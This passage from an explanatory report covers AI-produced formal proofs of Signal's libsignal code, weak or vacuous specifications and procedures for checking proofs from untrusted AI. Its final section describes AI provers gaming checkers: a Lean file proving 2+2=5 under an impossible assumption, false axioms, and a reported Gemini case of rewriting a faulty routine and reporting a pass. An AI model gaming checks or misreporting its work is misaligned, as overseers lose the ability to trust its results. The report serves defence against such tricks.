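where $m_i$ encrypts message i and H is a hash function. Nobody can run H backwards, so a thief who takes $c_5$ can't work out $m_4$, which gives forward secrecy. But the thief can compute $m_5$, $m_6$ and every later key. The programs therefore regularly choose new secret numbers a′ and b′ and mix $g^{a'b'}$ into the chain. A thief who only listens knows neither number and loses access. One who replaces $g^{a'}$ with a value of their own at that moment can stay in the conversation, which is why post-compromise security holds only if the attacker does not interfere with the update.

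If a programmer left out the step from $c_i$ to $c_{i+1}$ on both sides, every message would use the same key, and one stolen key would reveal the whole conversation. Alice and Bob could still read each other's messages, and a fuzzer looking for crashes would find nothing.

### From a security goal to Arm instructions

The proofs connect security goals like forward secrecy, which people state in prose, to machine code through a formal specification of the protocol. The specification describes what each party sends, receives and stores. One part of the argument shows that the specified protocol achieves the goals against every attacker in the model, and another shows that the machine code implements the specification.

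As in the seL4 proofs, the specification must not leave the code any choice that could leak a secret. One way to ensure this is to specify exactly which bytes the program sends for any given inputs, keys and random numbers.

Researchers and AI models wrote the specifications together, and human experts reviewed each one. *Шифрование Signal прошло математическую проверку Google. Но вопросы к безопасности остались* (Antipov, 2026) reports that Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5 helped with the specifications, while Gemini agents alone wrote the proofs. AlphaProof Code accepts a proof only if Lean's kernel has checked it against the approved specification.

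The code comes from libsignal version 0.105.4 and a companion library for quantum-resistant key updates. The team linked them into a small command-line program, libsignal-cli, and compiled it for 64-bit Arm processors running Linux. The verified part is about 560 KB, or 140,000 instructions. The proofs use a formal model of the Arm instructions, just as OSS-Verify uses one for RISC-V, so there is no need to trust the compiler.

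Chaudhuri and colleagues describe the libsignal code as unmodified, so the result is easier to apply to software in use than a proof about a patched library would be.

The chain has one deliberate gap, because the team specified how the basic cryptographic functions, such as encryption and hashing, should behave but did not verify them. Other proofs could fill part of this gap, such as CryptoProver's for Signal's elliptic-curve library, curve25519-dalek. But those proofs are written in Verus and concern Rust source code, so someone would still have to show that the compiled functions meet DeepMind's Lean specifications.

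### Symbolic and computational proofs

Cryptographers have two standard ways to define an attacker, and the Signal proofs use both.

A symbolic proof treats cryptography as perfect. positive-intentions' *ProVerif Verification*, the documentation of another implementation of the Signal protocol, explains that the attacker in this model can intercept, change and send messages but cannot break the cryptography itself. Messages are formulas, and the attacker can derive new ones only by fixed rules such as these:

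- From an encrypted message and its key, derive the message.
- From a and $g^b$, derive $g^{ab}$.
- From x, derive H(x).

A message is secret if no sequence of such steps, however long, produces it. The model has no rule for guessing, and it represents a key as a single symbol without a length. In the model, a one-byte key is therefore as secret as a 32-byte key, although in practice an attacker could find the one-byte key in at most 256 tries.

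A computational proof works with actual strings of bytes and allows the attacker to guess. It typically describes a game. The attacker submits two messages of equal length, the program encrypts one of them at random, and the attacker guesses which. Blind guessing succeeds half the time, so the attacker's *advantage* is the distance between the success rate and ½. A theorem then bounds the advantage against the protocol by the advantages against its ingredients:

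$$\text{Adv}_{\text{protocol}} \;\le\; n \cdot (\text{Adv}_{\text{key exchange}} + \text{Adv}_{\text{encryption}} + \text{Adv}_{\text{hash}}).$$

Here n grows with the number of conversations and messages, and the exact form of the bound differs between protocols. If n is 2⁴⁰ and the sum in brackets is 2⁻¹²⁸, the attacker's advantage is at most 2⁻⁸⁸. Nobody has proved that the terms in brackets are small, but cryptographers assume they are because decades of attempts have produced no fast attack.

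Large quantum computers would invalidate one of these assumptions, because they could recover $a$ from $g^a$. The key-exchange term would then be large, and the bound would guarantee nothing. A symbolic model can represent such a computer by adding a rule that lets the attacker derive $a$ from $g^a$. The attacker then knows every Diffie–Hellman value in the handshake but still lacks $s$, so the initial key remains secret.

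EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) sets out which attackers the proofs cover:

| | Computational proofs | Symbolic proof about quantum attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | Hard to break, by assumption | Perfect, apart from what a quantum computer could break |
| Attacker | Has an ordinary computer | Gets a quantum computer in the future |
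| Covers | Handshake and Triple Ratchet | Handshake only |
| Properties | Confidentiality, authenticity, forward secrecy, post-compromise security | Secrecy |

The quantum result addresses the risk that somebody may record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it later with a quantum computer, but it does not show that Signal is secure against quantum computers in general. The Triple Ratchet combines an older design, the Double Ratchet, with SPQR, a mechanism that regularly adds quantum-resistant secrets. The proof shows only that the combination is no weaker than the Double Ratchet alone. This could hold even if SPQR's secrets were public, since a hash of a secret value and a public one is still hard to guess. SPQR is meant to let a conversation recover from a theft of its keys even if the thief has a quantum computer, and the proofs do not show that this recovery works.

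### Five people and 6.5 million lines

Five people completed the proof work in four weeks and wrote none of the proofs by hand. That is at most about five person-months, presumably excluding the development of AlphaProof Code. The agents produced about 6.5 million lines of Lean, or 46 for every machine instruction. The typical OSS-Verify proof has about 33 lines of Rocq per instruction. Line counts in different languages are only roughly comparable, but the similarity suggests that most of the text deals with registers and memory, as it does in crash-freedom proofs, and comparatively little with cryptography.

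Published line counts differ. The page summary of DeepMind's announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), gives "over three million lines". But Newzroom dot Africa's *AI agents produced machine-checked proofs that Signal's encryption code meets its security* (2026) cites the announcement for more than six million, which agrees with the paper's 6.5 million. The summary probably preserves a count from before the work was finished, and 6.5 million is the figure to use.

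Nobody has to read the proofs, but they rest on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust. About 18,000 of these are specifications and definitions, and 8,000 describe how the machine code behaves. The total is 0.4% of the length of the proofs, but nine times as much as SymCrypt's experts had to read. Much of the difference is expected, because the Signal specifications describe attackers and a whole protocol, as well as a processor.

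The agents also audited their own work and flagged about 1% of the codebase for human review, though accounts differ on what the 1% refers to. *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* (2026) takes this to mean 1% of the proofs, which would be about 65,000 lines. Lean's kernel checks the proof steps, so human review is useful mainly for judging whether a definition means what its name suggests.

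Google has not published the cost. It told *Wired* that the method needs a lot of computing power, and Swarat Chaudhuri said there was still "a long distance to go" before it could cover all the world's software. The four weeks show how much human time AI can save, but without knowing the cost, we can't tell whether another project could afford the method.

### Two old bugs, put back

The proofs revealed no new vulnerability in the code they covered, but theorems that were too weak would have given the same result. To check for this, the team restored two real bugs that Signal had fixed long ago, each in a separate test build. One made libsignal save an unsafe session state. The other broke the check of a public key when two parties reconnected.

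*Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (Schneier, 2026) quotes *Wired*'s account that AlphaProof Code identified the bugs and showed that the protocol could not be verified. The agents proved that each altered build violates one of the symbolic security theorems. This is a stronger result than a failed proof, which could mean only that the agents had run out of time. A symbolic theorem covers every attacker, so a single successful attack refutes it, and Lean can check the attack like any other proof.

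The test shows that the specifications are strong enough to exclude these two bugs, neither of which necessarily crashes the program. But the team chose bugs it already knew about, so the result doesn't indicate how many others would go undetected. The test also covered only the symbolic theorems, which would miss a fault that makes keys easier to guess. Only the computational proofs could exclude such a fault.

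### Attacks that the theorems leave open

The theorems describe a test program in which two people exchange messages, each on a single device. They do not cover group chats, Signal's servers or sealed sender, a feature that hides who sent a message. The team also did not verify the Android and iOS apps. It expects the results to carry over if the apps run the protocol code unchanged. That is reasonable for the protocol logic, but the apps are different compiled programs, so the theorems do not apply to them directly.

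The team did not verify the code that generates keys, and every property above depends on that code. If it produced only a million different keys, an attacker could try them all, even if the rest of the program behaved exactly as specified. The proofs also do not cover side channels, such as timing leaks, or other secrets in memory. A leftover copy of an old key could let a thief read earlier messages even though the theorem about forward secrecy is true.

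The restriction to one device excludes an attack that uses device linking. Signal lets users link a second device, such as a laptop, to their account. Antipov points out that attackers have already used this feature to attach their own devices to protected chats. The attacker then receives the messages too, even though the encryption works as designed.

The proofs also assume that Alice and Bob already have each other's identity keys, the long-term keys that represent them. In practice Alice's app usually gets Bob's key from Signal's server, and a dishonest server could send a different one. Symbolic Software (2026) used its protocol checker, Verifpal, to model an attacker who replaces both identity keys. Confidentiality and authentication failed for all three messages in the model. The firm calls this expected, because updating keys doesn't help someone who has been talking to the wrong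 person from the start.

Signal addressed that problem separately in August 2026 with a feature called Automatic Key Verification. A public log records users' keys, and the app regularly fetches a short fingerprint of the whole log. The app also requires recent signatures from all three auditors, which are run by Signal, Cloudflare and Trail of Bits (Trail of Bits, 2026). A malicious server could show different people different versions of the log for at most a week before their apps displayed warnings. DeepMind's proofs do not cover this feature, so the claim that Alice is really talking to Bob still depends on unverified code and on the auditors.

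The proofs provide less assurance about other apps that use the Signal protocol. WhatsApp has its own software, and Antipov mentions a separate 2026 study that found differences between libsignal and WhatsApp Web's implementation.

### Earlier proofs and Signal Shot

Researchers had studied Signal's design for a decade before this. Cohn-Gordon and colleagues published a formal analysis of the protocol in 2016, and later work used automated protocol checkers. These proofs are about a description of the protocol, so a bug in the code doesn't make them false. The proofs can also contain mistakes. While translating an earlier academic analysis of the Double Ratchet into Lean, DeepMind's team found 15 gaps and errors in it, none of them in Signal's code. Lean requires a proof of every case, including those a human reader might accept as "similar".

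Others had also connected protocol proofs to code. Bhargavan, Bichhawat and colleagues (2021), in *DY**, presented a framework for symbolic proofs about executable protocol code. Nasrabadi (2025) developed CryptoBap, which checks the security of protocol implementations directly in Arm and RISC-V machine code. DeepMind claimed in its announcement that nobody had formally verified the implementation of a widely deployed protocol like Signal by any method. The paper's narrower claim, which is easier to defend, is that its proofs are the first to link a protocol's security guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation.

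A separate project, Signal Shot, aims to verify Signal from its Rust source code. Runtime Verification's *From Rust Source Code to Mathematical Proof* describes it as a programme, funded by the Beneficial AI Foundation, to prove the Signal messaging stack correct in Lean. The foundation's slides list formal models of the protocols (PQXDH, the Double Ratchet and SPQR) and their attackers as the first stage. Aeneas then translates the Rust code into Lean, as it did for SymCrypt.

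DeepMind's theorems apply to one executable, so a new version of libsignal, or the same version compiled for an iPhone, needs new proofs. A theorem about the Rust source would cover the code on any platform that the translation models, and engineers could update its proof as the code changes. But anyone relying on that theorem would have to trust Aeneas and the Rust compiler. Most of Signal's users run it on phones and get frequent updates, so the source-level proof may be more useful to them if Signal Shot completes it.

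DeepMind's agents may be able to repair their proofs quickly after each release, as an agent did for the xv6 kernel, but DeepMind has so far reported results for only one version. The projects could also share work, since both use Lean and DeepMind has published its specifications and proofs. If Signal Shot adopted the same description of the protocol, it could reuse the proofs that the protocol is secure and would have to show only that the Rust code follows that description.

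## When the specification is too weak or wrong

DeepMind's team put two old bugs back into libsignal because a finished proof doesn't show that its theorem was worth proving. Specifications go wrong in three main ways:

- They omit a requirement, so a program can meet them and still be insecure.
- Their assumptions can never all be true at once. They then hold vacuously, which means that every program meets them.
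- They misdescribe the environment, such as the processor, the network or the other programs on the machine.

### A decryption routine without a tag check

An encrypted message usually comes with an authentication tag, such as one from Poly1305, and the recipient must reject the message if the tag is wrong. In Dafny, a decryption routine might look like this:

```dafny
method Open(key: Key, nonce: Nonce, c: seq<u8>, tag: Tag)
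  returns (ok: bool, m: seq<u8>)
  ensures ok ==> |m| == |c|
{
  if tag != Mac(key, nonce, c) { return false, []; }
  return true, Xor(c, Stream(key, nonce, |c|));
}
```

`Mac` computes the tag. `Stream` expands the key and the nonce (a value that changes with every message) into as many pseudo-random bytes as there are in the message. `Xor` combines these bytes with the ciphertext `c`, bit by bit. The postcondition requires a successful call to return a message as long as the ciphertext.

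Without the line that begins with `if`, the routine still stays within its memory and its output still has the right length, so Dafny accepts it. But the routine now accepts every forgery. If Alice sends "PAY 100" encrypted, an attacker who knows where the amount is can change the message to "PAY 900" without knowing the key. Flipping one bit of the ciphertext flips the same bit of the message, and the codes for "1" and "9" differ in a single bit.

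The specification omitted a requirement. These two postconditions supply it:

```dafny
  ensures ok <==> tag == Mac(key, nonce, c)
  ensures m == if ok then Xor(c, Stream(key, nonce, |c|)) else []
```

Without the tag check, Dafny would now have to prove that every tag is correct, which is false, so the proof would fail. The double arrow is needed because a routine that rejected every message would pass if the arrow pointed only to the right.

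Even these postconditions are useless if the precondition is impossible to satisfy. Suppose the type `Nonce` allows only 12 bytes, and someone copies the line `requires |nonce| == 24` from a version of the cipher with longer nonces. No nonce can have both lengths, and anything follows from a contradiction, so Dafny would accept the routine even if its tag check were missing. It would also accept `ensures false`. A caller written in Dafny would expose the mistake because it could never prove the precondition, but an unverified C caller would run the code without any such check.

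The specification can also be wrong about the environment. In Dafny, `c` is a fixed sequence of bytes, but in a deployed program it may be a buffer that another process can write to. An attacker with that access could submit a genuine message, then replace the ciphertext after the routine checks the tag but before it decrypts. The program would then return forged text, even though the theorem about fixed sequences would still be true.

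### Bugs in systems that people proved by hand

Experts ran into all of these problems long before language models wrote specifications. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) report finding 16 bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, research systems that keep data consistent across several servers. The search took more than eight months.

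| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code that connects the verified program to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi treated a line break inside a client's data as the start of a new command |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification did not forbid carrying out the same request twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's build tool reported success when the solver had crashed |
| The protocols themselves | 0 | |

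Most of the 11 bugs in connecting code resulted from a wrong description of the environment. For example, Chapar's proofs assumed a reliable network, but its servers communicated over UDP, which can lose or duplicate packets. A duplicate could make a server apply an old update on top of a newer one, so a user could see the reply to a request but not the request itself.

IronFleet's specification did not require the server to discard duplicate requests, which clients send when they get no answer. The code did discard them, so that no request was carried out twice. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this feature by changing seven lines, and the altered server still passed verification. The developers confirmed the gap and added a comment to the source code, but did not consider it a bug. They had already known about it, and their understanding of the consistency property did not include duplicates.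 An application developer who understood the property differently could still have lost data, so whether a specification is too weak can depend on what its reader expects it to guarantee.

In Chapar, a test program was supposed to check that anyone who can see a post announcing a photo can also see the photo. Its assertion checked the post instead, inside a branch that runs only if the post says "Uploaded", so it was always true and could not detect a missing photo.

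The zero in the table is good evidence for verification. Four unverified systems of the same kind had 12 reported protocol bugs in one year, although they were much larger and had many more users. Fonseca and colleagues explain the difference by arguing that a verified component fails only if its developers make a mistake in the code and a matching one in the specification or the verifier.

The 2011 study of C compilers that Gopinathan mentioned reached a similar result. It ran randomly generated programs through 11 compilers and found more than 325 bugs, 11 of them in CompCert but none in its verified optimisation passes. Two of the CompCert bugs came from its model of the PowerPC processor. The instruction that reserves memory for a function stores the amount in a 16-bit field, which can't go below −32,768. The model omitted this limit, so CompCert generated an instruction with −44,432.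 The assembler, which runs next, rejected the instruction, so no faulty program resulted.

### Breaking the program on purpose

One way to test the specification is to delete the tag check and run the verifier again. If the proof still passes, the specification doesn't require the check. Fonseca and colleagues automated this for IronFleet with a tool that disables random pieces of code in a chosen function. It found versions that no longer discarded duplicates but still passed verification, after an average of 18 to about 8,000 attempts, depending on the function. A later tool, IronSpec, alters the specification instead of the program. Together with other checks, this uncovered ten specification bugs in six verified Dafny systems.

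An altered program that still passes verification may not reveal a weak specification, because the change may be harmless. Swapping the two sides of an addition, for example, doesn't affect the result. The verifier can also reject an altered program for reasons unrelated to the specification. *Spec-Harness* (2026) examines a score based on how many altered programs fail verification. The empty specification `ensures true` permits any result and should score 0, but it scored 0.09 because the verifier couldn't prove an unrelated range check in one altered program.

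Another test is to run the specification on examples. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) extends Verus to compile a specification into an ordinary Rust function, then tests whether the function accepts valid inputs and correct outputs and rejects invalid inputs and wrong outputs. For the decryption routine, a wrong output would be "ok" for a message whose tag has one flipped bit. The postcondition about length accepts this output, so it fails the test.

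Testing a specification against wrong outputs is essential, because one that is too weak but otherwise correct accepts every correct output. HACL*'s specifications don't need this test because they compute the output themselves.

### Proving that a specification determines the output

*DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) replaces such scores with evidence that anyone can re-check. An input is valid if it satisfies the precondition, and an output is allowed if it satisfies the postcondition. A specification is *strong* if it allows exactly one output for each valid input, *weak* if it allows more than one for some valid input, *vacuous* if no input is valid, and *infeasible* if some valid input has no allowed output.

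To show that a specification is strong, DafnyCert writes a small program that calls the method twice on equal inputs and asks Dafny to prove that the results are equal. When Dafny reasons about a call, it uses only the method's contract and ignores its code. It therefore has to prove

$$P(x) \;\text{ and }\; Q(x, y) \;\text{ and }\; Q(x, y') \;\;\Longrightarrow\;\; y = y'.$$

This is false for the decryption routine with the length postcondition, because the contract permits both "PAY 100" and "PAY 900" for the same ciphertext. It is true with the two stronger postconditions.

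A failed proof attempt is inconclusive, since the solver may have got stuck. DafnyCert then looks for a second program that meets the same specification but gives a different output for some input. One method in its data computes how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too high. The specification requires only that the answer not be negative. DafnyCert replaced the method's code with "return 0", which verified. For a ladder whose only rung is at height 463, with a maximum step of 1, the original returns 462 and the replacement returns 0.

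DafnyCert also tests for contradictory assumptions, like those about the nonce, by adding `assert false` to the end of the program that makes the two calls. If Dafny can prove this assertion, the assumptions contradict each other and DafnyCert rejects the certificate. Dafny may miss a subtle contradiction, so a certificate with contradictory assumptions can still pass.

The tool produced certificates for 3,570 of 3,910 benchmark methods, or 91.3%. An agent running Claude Sonnet 5 completed 336 of the remaining 340 for about $90, and the researchers did the last four by hand. In total, 3,323 specifications were weak, and many of these had been labelled strong. In one benchmark, a language model had written both the specifications and their labels, and 252 of the 359 specifications it had labelled strong in single-method files were weak. Human annotators had labelled a smaller set of 218 and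 mislabelled weak specifications as strong 19 times.

These are short exercises, not industrial code. Silva and colleagues also distinguish a specification's strength from its correctness. Philipp's agents, for example, put the fields of an SSH key in the wrong order in their code. A specification with the same mistake would determine every byte of the output and still be wrong.

A specification that allows more than one output is weak, but that isn't always a fault. seL4's specification deliberately leaves open which thread runs next, and a specification that requires only that a program never crash is weak in the same sense. To certify that code lacks a class of vulnerabilities, a specification only has to exclude every program with that kind of bug. Deliberately inserting such bugs tests this more directly than checking whether the output is unique.

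### Contracts that have to work together

A library's users call several of its functions in sequence, so one function's contract has to guarantee enough for callers to meet the next function's requirements. *Function Contracts and Beyond* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) illustrates this with a linked list. A contract for the function that adds an item might guarantee only that the result is "some list", which is true and easy to prove but too weak. The function that counts the items requires a list short enough for the count to fit in an integer, and a caller can't establish that from "some list". The contract for adding an item has to state that the new list is the old one with the item in front.

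Accord, a system by Li and colleagues, has agents write contracts and Rocq proofs for existing C libraries, along with a protocol that describes the permitted sequences of calls. Rocq checks that the contracts support the protocol. To rule out a vacuous protocol, Accord also constructs a sequence that uses every public function and proves that each call's conditions can be met. People then judge whether the contracts and the protocol match the library's requirements. Li and colleagues call the combination an assurance case.

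Accord proved memory safety for 259 functions in seven test cases, including industrial cryptographic code. Two cases also have proofs of functional correctness. The team estimates that human review took between ten minutes and eight hours per case, or about 26 hours in all. Machine time was up to 2,700 hours.

In one library, this review found a bug that the proofs could have hidden. An implementation of the signature scheme SLH-DSA lets the caller supply a buffer of random bytes and choose the algorithm in separate calls. The agent's contract for supplying the buffer required the caller to have chosen the algorithm already. Nothing in that function's own proof needed this condition, so a reviewer looked at what happens without it:

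- Before anyone chooses an algorithm, the expected buffer length is 0, so the library accepts an empty buffer.
- Choosing the algorithm changes the expected length to 16 but leaves the buffer alone.
- The next function copies 16 bytes from the empty buffer and reads memory it shouldn't.

The library's developers have since fixed the bug. If everyone had accepted the precondition as a reasonable requirement on callers, the proofs could have succeeded with the bug still in the code. An overly strict precondition can therefore be as dangerous as an overly weak postcondition. For each precondition, reviewers should check which uses it excludes and whether anything stops a real caller from trying them.

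### Why fuzzing harnesses make poor specifications

OSS-Verify avoids such questions by using existing fuzzing harnesses as specifications. Lim and colleagues argue that this gives the wrong specification, because the author of a harness wanted to feed random bytes to a library efficiently, not to describe how people use it. Their example is a library that opens a stream of data, reads from it in pieces and closes it. These lines do the reading:

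```c
if (len > h->cap) len = h->cap;   /* should be h->cap - h->pos */
memcpy(buf, h->data + h->pos, len);
h->pos += len;
```

Here `cap` is the size of the stream and `pos` is the current position. The harness reads once, from position 0, where the faulty limit is correct, so it can be proved never to crash. But if a program reads 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte stream, the second read starts at position 40 and runs 16 bytes past the end.

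Lim and colleagues propose *verification harnesses*, which cover every legal use of the library and no others. Such a harness treats its input as a list of instructions. One byte selects an operation (open, read or close), the next supplies its argument, and the harness skips any operation that isn't legal at that point. If it called the functions in random order instead, it could crash by reading from a closed stream, and the theorem would be false because of the caller's mistake rather than the library's. The legal uses include two reads of 40 bytes, so the no-crash theorem is false and an attempt to prove it should expose the bug.

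Agents extract the rules about order from the library's code and documentation and write them in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. One rule for the example is

$$\mathbf{G}\,\bigl(\text{close} \to \mathbf{X}\,(\neg\,\text{read} \;\mathbf{W}\; \text{open})\bigr).$$

It states that always (**G**), after a close, from the next call onwards (**X**), no read occurs unless an open comes first (**W**).

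The team built new verification harnesses for 29 of the 32 libraries whose OSS-Verify proofs are public. On average, the old harnesses used 22.1% of a library's public functions, and the new ones used 89.3%. For cJSON, a JSON parser, the share rose from 6.5% to 100%. These figures probably understate the improvement because they measure only the share of functions used, not how many different sequences of calls a harness allows.

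Lim and colleagues have released the harnesses as challenges and have not proved them. The proofs will be harder because they need an invariant that holds after any number of calls. In the example, the invariant is that `pos` never exceeds `cap`, which the bug violates. The proposal also gives up one of OSS-Verify's advantages, since an agent now writes part of the specification. If the agent extracts a rule that is too strict, the harness will skip the calls that trigger a bug. For this reason, people checked the 29 harnesses against the documentation.

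### Can a person judge the word "verified"?

Keles has a more general objection. A bug report claims that a failing input exists, and another person can check this by running the program on that input and watching it crash. A verification claim covers all inputs, and a single mistake in the definitions, the machine model or the prover can invalidate it. The proof needs no human review, but those other parts do, and they are hard to review.

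Readers used to have indirect reasons to trust a research group's claim that it had verified a kernel or compiler. The group's members had spent years on the work and staked their reputations on the theorem being meaningful, and other experts had reviewed the work and built on it. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the volume of "verified" software by perhaps a thousand, far more than those experts can examine. He wants people to stop calling software verified and instead name the properties proved and list what must still be trusted.

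He is right about the label. In lean-zip's case, it told users nothing about which parts the theorem covered.

He is less persuasive about what people can judge. The stronger specification of the decryption routine adds two lines, plus definitions of `Mac` and `Stream` that a reviewer can compare with a published standard. Approving those lines rules out every forgery with a wrong tag, however long the implementation is, while reviewing a bug report settles only one input.

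Doubts about a specification can also take the form Keles prefers, a bug report with an example that anyone can run to see what is wrong. A decryption routine that passes verification without checking the tag shows a flaw in the specification, as does the ladder program that always returns 0. Failing to find such a program is weaker evidence in the specification's favor, like a fuzzing campaign that finds no crashes.

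This answer works only where a short specification exists. Keles doubts that one will ever exist for a user interface, where much of what people mean by "correct" is a matter of taste. A review of two lines also doesn't cover the much longer models of the processor and Linux.

### If AI writes the specification too

The redundancy that protected IronFleet's protocols depends on the code and the specification having different faults. If one model misreads a standard and writes both from that misreading, both contain the same fault and the proof succeeds despite it.

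Current evidence on AI-written specifications is mixed. Agarwal and colleagues gave models 581 programming-contest problems in plain English and asked them to write only the specifications. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 77.8% right, and other leading models got 51% to 58%. Newer models may do better. The models often wrote faulty specifications for problems they could solve with correct code. Another language model, asked to judge the specifications, missed 26% of the faults, making it a poor substitute for running them.

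A high rate of successful proofs can hide weak or wrong specifications. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce an earlier system that writes programs in Dafny and translates them into Python. On one set of simple problems, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of those had no postcondition. Dafny had checked that these programs terminate and stay within array bounds, but not that they solve the problem. The instructions had not asked for postconditions, so the fault lies in reporting the 99.1% as a measure of correctness. The team's own system requires a postcondition that refers to a separate specification, but 11% of its verified programs still failed hidden tests on one benchmark, and 15% failed on another.

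Models also produce vacuous statements. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), an article from the company Runtime Verification, describes a test in which a model had to formalise the deliberately wrong step "if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51" (the correct value is 45). The model declared x to be a whole number. The false step became provable because no whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5.

In one reported case, researchers asked Claude for a model of the protocol code in Etcd, a widely used database. Claude returned more or less the specification from the appendix of the original paper on that protocol. The result passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. An agent working only towards a finished proof has no reason to notice such a mismatch.

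The tests described above work the same way whoever wrote the specification, but someone has to choose which wrong outputs to try and which bugs to insert. A model that fails to cover forged tags in the specification may also fail to cover them in the tests. Agarwal and colleagues took some of their test cases from contestants who had tried to break one another's programs. Those cases revealed faulty specifications that the contest's official tests had missed.

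## How to accept a proof from an untrusted AI

Even if the specification is good, the recipient still has to check that the proof proves that specification. A person who submits a proof usually wants it to be right, but a language model that keeps working until a checker accepts its output is better treated as an optimiser for acceptance. It searches for anything that stops the errors, which could be a valid proof or false axioms like CryptoProver's.

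Early users of proof assistants were not trying to get false proofs accepted. *Validating a Lean Proof*, part of the official Lean Language Reference, distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which mislead the user or exploit bugs. It groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with the malicious ones.

### A false theorem that Lean accepts

This Lean file appears to prove that 2 + 2 = 5:

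```lean
variable (n : Nat) (h : n < 0)
include h

theorem two_and_two : 2 + 2 = 5 :=
  absurd h (Nat.not_lt_zero n)
```

The first two lines add a natural number n and the assumption n < 0 to every theorem below them. So Lean has proved only that *if* some natural number is below zero, then 2 + 2 = 5, which is true but useless. The editor still shows the double blue check mark that normally means a finished proof. The trick is obvious in five lines of code, but in a real project the `variable` line could be thousands of lines above the theorem. In a discussion among Lean users, Rute (2025) gives inconsistent variables as a simple example of how an AI might make a bad proof look believable, though such tricks were still rare at the time.

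Some proof engineers conclude that a formal proof from an AI deserves no more automatic trust than a statistic. Proof assistants include powerful features for their users' convenience, and an optimiser can use all of them. A Lean file can run arbitrary code while it compiles and define notation that changes what a later theorem means. ACL2, an older proof assistant, accepts arbitrary Lisp code from a file that declares a "trust tag", which is enough to prove that 1 + 1 = 3. The checkers also have bugs. In early 2026, the issue tracker for Agda, another proof assistant, had 83 entries labelled as proofs of false statements, nine of them still open.

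A model may replace the program instead of the theorem. In one reported case, researchers asked an early version of Gemini to test a deliberately faulty sorting routine. The model rewrote the routine correctly, tested its own version and reported a pass.

However, a program can detect most of these tricks. An extra assumption changes the theorem's formal statement, an invented axiom appears in a list of the proof's axioms, and a swapped program differs from the original file. Detecting these changes takes no judgement, unlike deciding whether a specification is right. The exception is a proof that exploits a bug in the checker, because that checker will accept it.

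### The recipient's procedure

The recipient should settle the specification before proof work starts and keep it where the AI can't edit it. This catches weakened theorems and added assumptions. Settling it first matters because after weeks of proof work, it becomes tempting to accept a slightly weaker theorem that already has a proof. If the specification turns out to be wrong, a person should approve the correction, as the liblzma team did.

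The next step is to rebuild everything from source in a clean environment, with the recipient's own build settings. This catches outdated or doctored compiled files, and settings that skip proofs, like the one that hid faults in libcrux. Lean's proof procedures can perform any action, so the build should run in a sandbox, which limits what a program can do to the rest of the computer.

A complete rebuild can also expose circular reasoning. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes a proof that Claude agents produced in eleven days in August 2026. Their platform compiled each of the 29,511 theorems separately, assuming the statements that theorem depended on. If theorem A relies on B and B relies on A, both can pass such a check without either being true. The team therefore recompiled every theorem outside the platform, then built them all as one Lean project, which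 can't contain such a circle.

Then the recipient lists every axiom and unproved assumption. In Lean, the command `#print axioms` does this for a theorem and everything it depends on. An unfinished proof appears in the list as an axiom called `sorryAx`. Three standard axioms are harmless, and allowing only those is safer than searching for bad ones, because the names of bad axioms can vary. According to the Lean manual, proofs by compiled code appear as `Lean.trustCompiler`, but the corresponding axiom had a different name in Trail of Bits' false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Any further axiom needs its own justification, and Rute estimates that each one makes a proof twice as hard to trust.

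A second, independently written checker should then replay the proof. This catches bugs in the first checker, unless the second has the same bug or the proof exploits a different bug in each.

Finally, the recipient checks that the proved code is the deployed code. For a proof about an executable, the recipient compares the bytes in the theorem with the installed file, usually through a cryptographic hash. For a proof about source code, the recipient has to compile the proved source and trust the compiler. This check catches proofs about a patched library, a build with different settings, or a program that the AI rewrote without saying so. The RISC-V proofs for open-source libraries would usually fail this check.

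### Lean's comparator

Lean's *Comparator* documents a tool that automates much of this procedure. The recipient writes a challenge file that states the theorem and leaves out the proof. The AI supplies a solution file with the same theorem and a proof. Comparator then works as follows:

- It builds both files in a sandbox that lets them write almost nowhere outside the project's build directory.
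- It exports the results to a separate format, because a sophisticated attacker could corrupt Lean's own compiled files.
- It checks that the theorem, and every definition its statement uses, is the same in both files.
- It compares the axioms with a list that the recipient has approved.
- It replays the solution through Lean's proof kernel and, if the recipient wants, through nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust.

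The file above would fail at the third step because the challenge states 2 + 2 = 5, but the solution proves it only under an impossible assumption. A proof would also fail there if the AI had redefined the `Mac` function in a decryption routine to return a constant.

Lean offers several weaker checks, and the manual presents them as a sequence in which each catches more than the last.

| Check | What it adds | What can still get through |
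|---|---|---|
| Check marks in the editor | Finds gaps in this proof and honest bugs in proof procedures | Gaps and false axioms in the lemmas it uses |
| `#print axioms` | Finds those gaps and axioms | Theorems that a program added without a kernel check |
| `lean4checker` | Replays the stored proofs through the kernel | Code that attacks the computer or changes what the theorem means |
| Comparator | Isolates the build and compares the statements | Kernel bugs, sandbox escapes and a wrong challenge file |

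The Lean Language Reference recommends comparator only for high-risk uses, such as competitions with large prizes. A security certificate is also a high-risk use, since attackers may profit from any flaw it hides.

Comparator must run before anyone compiles the AI's files in the ordinary way, because the code in them could alter the challenge file. The sandbox also has a known vulnerability that Linux 7.1 will fix, and Lean's instructions include a workaround.

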